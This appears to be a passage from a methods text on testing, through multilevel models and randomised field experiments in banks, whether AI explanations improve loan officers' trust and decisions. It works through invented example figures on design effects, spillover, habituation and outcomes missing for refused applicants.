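*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that explanations are useful only where staff have time to consider them and routines for discussing them. A bank could test this by giving some teams an extra hour a week to consider and discuss explanations.

*Explainability in Context* (2025) uses "multilevel" in its title to describe a framework that matches explanations to different audiences, from developers to society at large, so the word in a title does not always refer to people within teams.

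Testing an account that spans decisions, people and organisations requires a study that varies both explanations and working conditions. Two field experiments come close, but each varied only one of these. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Krakowski and colleagues varied work procedures, authority, training and incentives in a pharmaceutical company's sales force. Sales staff did better when these conditions suited their way of thinking, and AI without such tailoring could leave them worse off than before. Wang and colleagues had people and an algorithm assess loan applications together, and varied whether people saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm did better together than either did alone, with or without the rationale.

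### Predictions that could fail

No result can refute the claim that explanations help "in the right context", because a researcher can always blame the context. To make an account testable, researchers need to state before collecting data what result they expect at each link between decisions, people and organisations, and how large an effect would matter.

| Link | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Explanation to understanding | Officers who see explanations are better at predicting what the model will recommend for new applicants |
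| Understanding to calibrated trust | Officers who understand the model better give more accurate estimates of how likely each recommendation is to be right |
| Calibrated trust to appropriate reliance | Bringing officers' trust closer to the model's real reliability makes them reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice |
| Appropriate reliance to better decisions | Officers who rely on the model more appropriately make fewer or less costly errors |
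| Better decisions to organisational use | Teams that make better decisions earn more per application without longer queues |

The last two predictions need separate measures because accuracy and profit can change in different directions. The special issue also describes an experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at an American car-parts retailer, where letting managers adjust the forecasts used by the stock algorithm raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average. The researchers concluded that forecast accuracy alone was not enough to judge the system.

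### A model of decisions within people within teams

Bank data are nested, with many decisions per officer, several officers per team and several teams per bank. One officer's decisions resemble each other because the officer is careful or careless in all of them. Decisions within a team are also alike because its officers share a manager and a local economy. An analysis that treats 10,000 decisions by 50 officers as 10,000 independent observations will make its estimates look far more precise than they are.

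A **multilevel model** gives each person and each team its own term. Let $Y_{ijk}$ be 1 if officer $j$ in team $k$ makes the correct final decision on case $i$, and 0 otherwise. A logistic model predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct decision:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y_{ijk}=1)}{\Pr(Y_{ijk}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{ijk} + \beta_2 A_{ijk} + \beta_3 E_{ijk}A_{ijk} + \beta_4 T_k + \beta_5 E_{ijk}T_k + u_k + v_{jk}$$

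Here $E$ is 1 if the officer sees an explanation, $A$ is 1 if the AI is right, and $T$ is 1 if the team earns a bonus for correct decisions. The terms $u_k$ and $v_{jk}$ measure how far a team and an officer, respectively, differ from the average. The values below are invented.

| Coefficient | Example | What it tests |
|---|---:|---|
| $\beta_0$ | −0.4 | Nothing by itself; it sets the starting point, with unexplained wrong advice and no bonus |
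| $\beta_1$ | −0.3 | Whether explanations help or harm when the AI is wrong and there is no bonus |
| $\beta_2$ | 1.8 | How much better officers do when unexplained advice is right than when it is wrong |
| $\beta_3$ | 0.7 | Whether explanations help more when the AI is right than when it is wrong |
| $\beta_4$ | 0.2 | Whether the bonus improves decisions made without explanations |
| $\beta_5$ | 0.4 | Whether the bonus changes the effect of explanations |

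For a typical officer in a typical team, these values give the following chances of a correct decision:

| | AI wrong, unexplained | AI wrong, explained | AI right, unexplained | AI right, explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bonus | 40% | 33% | 80% | 86% |
| Bonus | 45% | 48% | 83% | 92% |

Explanations only make officers follow the AI more when there is no bonus, but improve their decisions when there is one, whether the AI is right or wrong. The coefficient $\beta_5$ measures this difference, which is a cross-level effect because a condition of the team changes how an explanation affects one person's decision.

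A positive $\beta_3$ does not prove that officers have learned to tell good advice from bad. Explanations that only persuade officers to follow advice would also make $\beta_3$ positive, because they would help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong. To show better judgement, explanations must help in at least one of these situations without harming in the other. For teams without a bonus, this requires checking the effect of explanations separately for wrong advice ($\beta_1$) and right advice ($\beta_1+\beta_3$).

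The equation also assumes that the bonus has the same effect on the log-odds whether the AI is right or wrong. A bonus for catching errors might matter only when the AI is wrong, and a researcher who expects this should add $A \times T$ and $E \times A \times T$. Several officers may judge the same file, so the model should include a term for each file's difficulty. It should also let the effect of explanations vary between officers and teams, or the estimate of $\beta_5$ will look more certain than it is.

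If a study covers several banks, its statistical model needs a further term for each bank. Data from one bank cannot show how much banks differ, no matter how many decisions its officers make.

### When individual trust can become team trust

Researchers usually measure a team's trust by averaging its members' questionnaire scores. Suppose five officers in one branch rate their trust in the model at 5, 5, 6, 5 and 4 out of 7, and five in another give 3, 7, 7, 3 and 5. Both averages are 5, but only the officers in the first branch have similar levels of trust.

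A common measure of **within-team agreement** compares the variance of a team's scores, $s^2$, with the variance expected if people answered at random:

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{random}}}$$

On a seven-point scale, random answers have a variance of 4. The first branch has a variance of 0.5, which gives an agreement of 0.875, and the second has a variance of 4, which gives an agreement of zero. Researchers often want an agreement of at least 0.7 before they treat an average as a shared belief, though that threshold is only a convention.

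Agreement is not enough, because if every team in the bank agreed on 5, team trust could not explain why some teams make better decisions. The **intraclass correlation** measures how much of the variation lies between teams:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between teams}}{\text{variance between teams} + \text{variance within teams}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.05, teams account for 5 per cent of the variation in trust scores. Averaging over $m$ members then gives a team score with a reliability of

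$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

This is 0.61 with 30 members but only 0.34 with 10. If a researcher averaged scores within teams that small, chance would account for most of the differences between the teams' averages.

The wording of a survey item also affects what it measures. "I trust the model" measures one person's trust, while "People in my team trust the model" measures a shared belief, and the answers may differ. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 reports, found that experimenters mostly measured trust with self-reports that varied widely and seldom used standard scales, which makes studies harder to compare.

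A team's average would hide disagreement among its members, and that disagreement may be important. For example, one sceptic among five officers might catch errors that the other four miss.

### What to randomise

A bank could decide at random which cases, which officers or which teams get explanations. It could also give explanations to every team eventually and randomise the starting dates.

| What the bank randomises | What the comparison identifies | How spillover spoils it |
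|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The immediate effect of an explanation on a case, for officers who see some explanations | Officers apply what they learned from explained cases to unexplained ones |
| Officers | The effect of regular exposure on one person | Officers with explanations talk to colleagues without them |
| Teams | The effect on a whole team, including what its members tell each other | Staff move between teams, or teams share a manager |
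| Starting dates | The effect of introducing explanations, if the analysis allows for changes over time | Teams still waiting hear about the explanations and change early |

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 of which dealt with how people change as they use it. The paper also calculates how much these changes can matter when a trial randomises decisions.

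In a simple version of their calculation, seeing an AI's advice for the first time makes an officer 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and constant exposure adds another 20 points as a habit forms. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no decisions, each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points of accuracy. Showing the advice on every case therefore raises accuracy by 30 × 0.6 = 18 points. In a trial that shows it on a random half of cases, only half the habit forms, so agreement rises by 10 + 10 = 20 points and the measured gain is 20 × 0.6 = 12 points. The trial would miss a third of the benefit, however many cases it included.

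Randomising officers avoids this problem, but officers who see explanations can still talk about them to colleagues in the control group. If explanations improve an officer's accuracy by 5 points and control-group colleagues who hear about them improve by 2, the trial will measure an effect of only 3. A field study by Liu and colleagues, also in the special issue, found that peers influence how ride-sharing drivers use algorithms. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when other drivers' actions contradicted it. Wang and Baiocchi point out that officers can also affect each other without talking, by competing for something scarce. Examples might be intensive-care beds in a hospital or a monthly lending limit in a bank. Where this happens, they recommend randomising whole groups or sites.

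To separate first reactions from habits, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge". Some people always have the AI's help and some never do, while others start or stop at random dates. Their trials randomise the whole of the AI's assistance, but a bank could apply the design to explanations by showing the recommendation to everyone. Suppose the bank finds these results in month six:

| Officer's experience of explanations | Correct decisions in month six |
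|---|---:|
| Never had them | 77% |
| First had them in month six | 81% |
| Had them throughout | 79% |
| Had them until month six, then lost them | 74% |

The immediate effect is 81 − 77 = 4 points, which is all a one-day test would have found. The habituation effect, the change from repeated exposure, is 79 − 81 = −2 points. Together they make a global effect of 2 points, which is what the bank would gain from using explanations permanently. In the last row, officers who lose their explanations do 3 points worse than those who never had them, a sign that they have lost some skill. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect.

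This design needs more people because it divides them among more groups. Wang and Baiocchi simulated a trial in which people gradually came to agree with the AI more. When full exposure raised agreement by 20 points, the double wedge needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomising decisions did. It needed about 3,678 when full exposure raised agreement by only 5 points. They also assumed that decision-makers do not influence each other, so a bank whose officers talk to each other would have to introduce or withdraw explanations for whole teams at once.

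### How much information 600 people provide

Randomising teams makes a large study smaller than it looks. If a bank has 600 officers in 20 teams of 30, and the intraclass correlation of their accuracy is 0.05, each officer partly repeats information already provided by teammates. The usual correction, called the design effect, is

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.05 = 2.45.$$

Dividing 600 by 2.45 gives about 245. For a comparison between teams, the 600 officers provide as much information as 245 independent people.

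| Teams | Officers per team | Officers in total | Equivalent independent people |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 245 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 304 |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 490 |

Doubling the number of teams adds the equivalent of 245 independent people, while doubling the size of each team adds only 59. With 20 teams and this correlation, the total could never exceed 400, however large the teams were.

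A claim about team incentives would rest on 20 teams, probably ten with the bonus and ten without. One excellent manager in the bonus group could noticeably change the result. With 20 teams, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations, four times the average effect of explanations that Haag found. To detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations by randomising teams of 30, researchers would need about 9,500 officers in more than 300 teams.

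The correction does not apply in the same way if the bank randomises explanations among officers within each team, because officers who get explanations then share a manager and local economy with those who don't. This design estimates the effect of explanations much more precisely. But its estimate of how a bonus changes that effect still depends on comparing ten teams with ten others, and conversation between teammates can distort the results.

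### Why randomising explanations does not randomise trust

Even a perfect experiment on explanations leaves it uncertain whether they improve decisions by increasing trust. Suppose officers who receive explained advice trust the system more and make better decisions. The added trust may have improved their decisions, or the explanation may have improved them directly, by exposing a mistake in the file, while also raising officers' confidence in the system.

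The experiment on car prices by Matschak and colleagues, for example, randomised explanations but not trust. The correlation between seeing explanations and trusting the AI's competence was 0.097, too small to distinguish from chance. That trust correlated more strongly with giving up right answers (0.263), but people who were unsure about cars may have both trusted the AI more and given up more right answers. Multiplying the two correlations gives a rough estimate of less than 0.03 for the effect of explanations on giving up right answers through trust. The researchers also tried two other statistical models, but neither allowed for the possibility that people's behaviour influenced their trust.

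Testing whether trust causes better decisions therefore requires changing trust while keeping the explanation the same. One way is to vary the order of practice cases. Every officer could see the same 20 recommendations, 16 right and 4 wrong. Half the officers would see the errors at the beginning, and the rest would see them at the end. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which early mistakes made people sceptical of later advice. Both groups would have the same evidence about the model, so a difference between the groups' later decisions would most likely be due to their attitude to it.

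That would test whether more or less trust changes decisions. Testing calibrated trust requires a further manipulation, such as telling some officers truthfully that the model does well on salaried applicants and badly on self-employed ones. But this information could help officers directly, without changing how much they trust the model. Since each manipulation has its own weakness, the case that trust affects decisions would be much stronger if several different manipulations led to the same result.

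### Outcomes that only approved applicants reveal

A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for experiments where outcomes are missing in this way, and applies it to a trial of algorithmic advice for a judge making pretrial release decisions. Researchers randomise, case by case, whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation, and assume that seeing it affects the outcome only by changing the decision. At a bank, this means that what the loan officer sees may change whether a borrower gets a loan, but not the borrower's chance of repaying it.

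Suppose the bank randomly splits 200 applicants in half, and officers see explanations for only one group. As before, a repaid loan earns £3,000 and a default costs £10,000.

| | Unexplained advice | Explained advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved and repaid | 56 | 51 |
| Approved and defaulted | 14 | 9 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 30 | 40 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 20% | 15% |
| Profit | £28,000 | £63,000 |

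The default rate may have fallen because officers refused more people rather than because their judgement improved. Without explanations, they made between 56 correct decisions, if all 30 refused applicants would have repaid, and 86, if none would have.

Randomisation makes it possible to say more about the difference between the groups. If $G$ applicants in each group would repay, the number of correct decisions is

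$$\text{approved and repaid} + (100 - G - \text{approved and defaulted}).$$

$G$ is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out. The difference is (51 − 9) − (56 − 14) = 0, so explanations did not change accuracy. They led to five fewer defaults and five more wrongly refused borrowers, which helped the bank's profit but harmed those five people.

These totals still do not show whether the AI and the officer were right in each case, which the multilevel model requires. The bank could collect this data by approving a small random sample of applicants whatever the AI and the officer recommend. If 40 per cent of the people it would normally refuse defaulted, the bank would lose an average of £2,200 on each loan to this group, or £1.1 million on 500 such loans. Defaulting would also harm the borrowers, so a responsible bank would keep the loans small and leave out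 applicants who clearly could not afford them. The results would then provide no evidence about those applicants.

### A study that could refute the account

Ten banks could run a suitable study together, each contributing eight teams of 15 loan officers from separate branches, for a total of 1,200 officers in 80 teams. All the officers would use the same model, which the banks would agree not to update during the study.

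In the first year, the banks would approve some one-year loans at random, then use these applications as test files once the outcomes were known. For the next 18 months, every officer would judge ten test files a month, mixed in with ordinary work. Officers would know that some files were tests but not which ones. The banks would then follow the ordinary loans for another year, so the study would last three and a half years.

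All officers would receive recommendations without explanations for the first three months. From month four, half of the teams would see explanations, and half of the teams with explanations and half of those without would earn a bonus for correct decisions on the test files. In month 13, half of the teams with explanations would lose them, and half of those without would get them. Each bank would randomly assign one team to each of the eight resulting combinations of explanation schedule and bonus. In a training session before month four, officers would see right and wrong practice recommendations in different orders, and researchers would measure their trust and their decisions on 20 test files the same day.

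| Level | Measures |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the officer was right, whether the AI was right, and minutes spent on the file |
| Officer | Success at predicting the model's recommendations, estimated probability that each one is right, and a trust questionnaire every three months |
| Team | Agreement on trust, number of overrides, and how often teammates make the same mistake |
| Bank | Profit per application including refusals, waiting times, and successful appeals by applicants |

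If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the study could estimate the effect of explanations between months 4 and 12 to within about 1.5 points. It could not confirm a benefit as small as Haag's average, which would be 0.9 points here, so the banks would have to agree beforehand on the smallest gain worth having, such as two points. The study could estimate how much the bonus changes the effect of explanations only to within about three points, and ten banks would be too few to show which kinds of bank benefit most.

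An estimated gain of zero, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, would rule out the predicted gain of two points. A gain of three points would not be enough to confirm the account, because any of its causal steps could still be wrong. If officers with explanations were no better than those without at predicting the model's recommendations, the gain could not have come from a better understanding of the model. If the order of the practice cases substantially changed officers' trust but not which recommendations they followed, the account would be wrong about the effect of trust on that choice.

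The results on wrong advice would be the most important test of appropriate reliance. If explanations raised accuracy overall but lowered it on the files where the AI was wrong, they would have worked by making officers follow the AI more often. The claim that organisations shape the effect of explanations would fail if the bonus changed that effect by less than an amount fixed in advance, say four points. A benefit that appeared in month 4 but had gone by month 12 would refute any claim about lasting practice, even if the average over the nine months was positive.

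The last link would fail if officers made better decisions on the test files but their teams earned no more per application, or if applicants waited so long that the good ones borrowed elsewhere.
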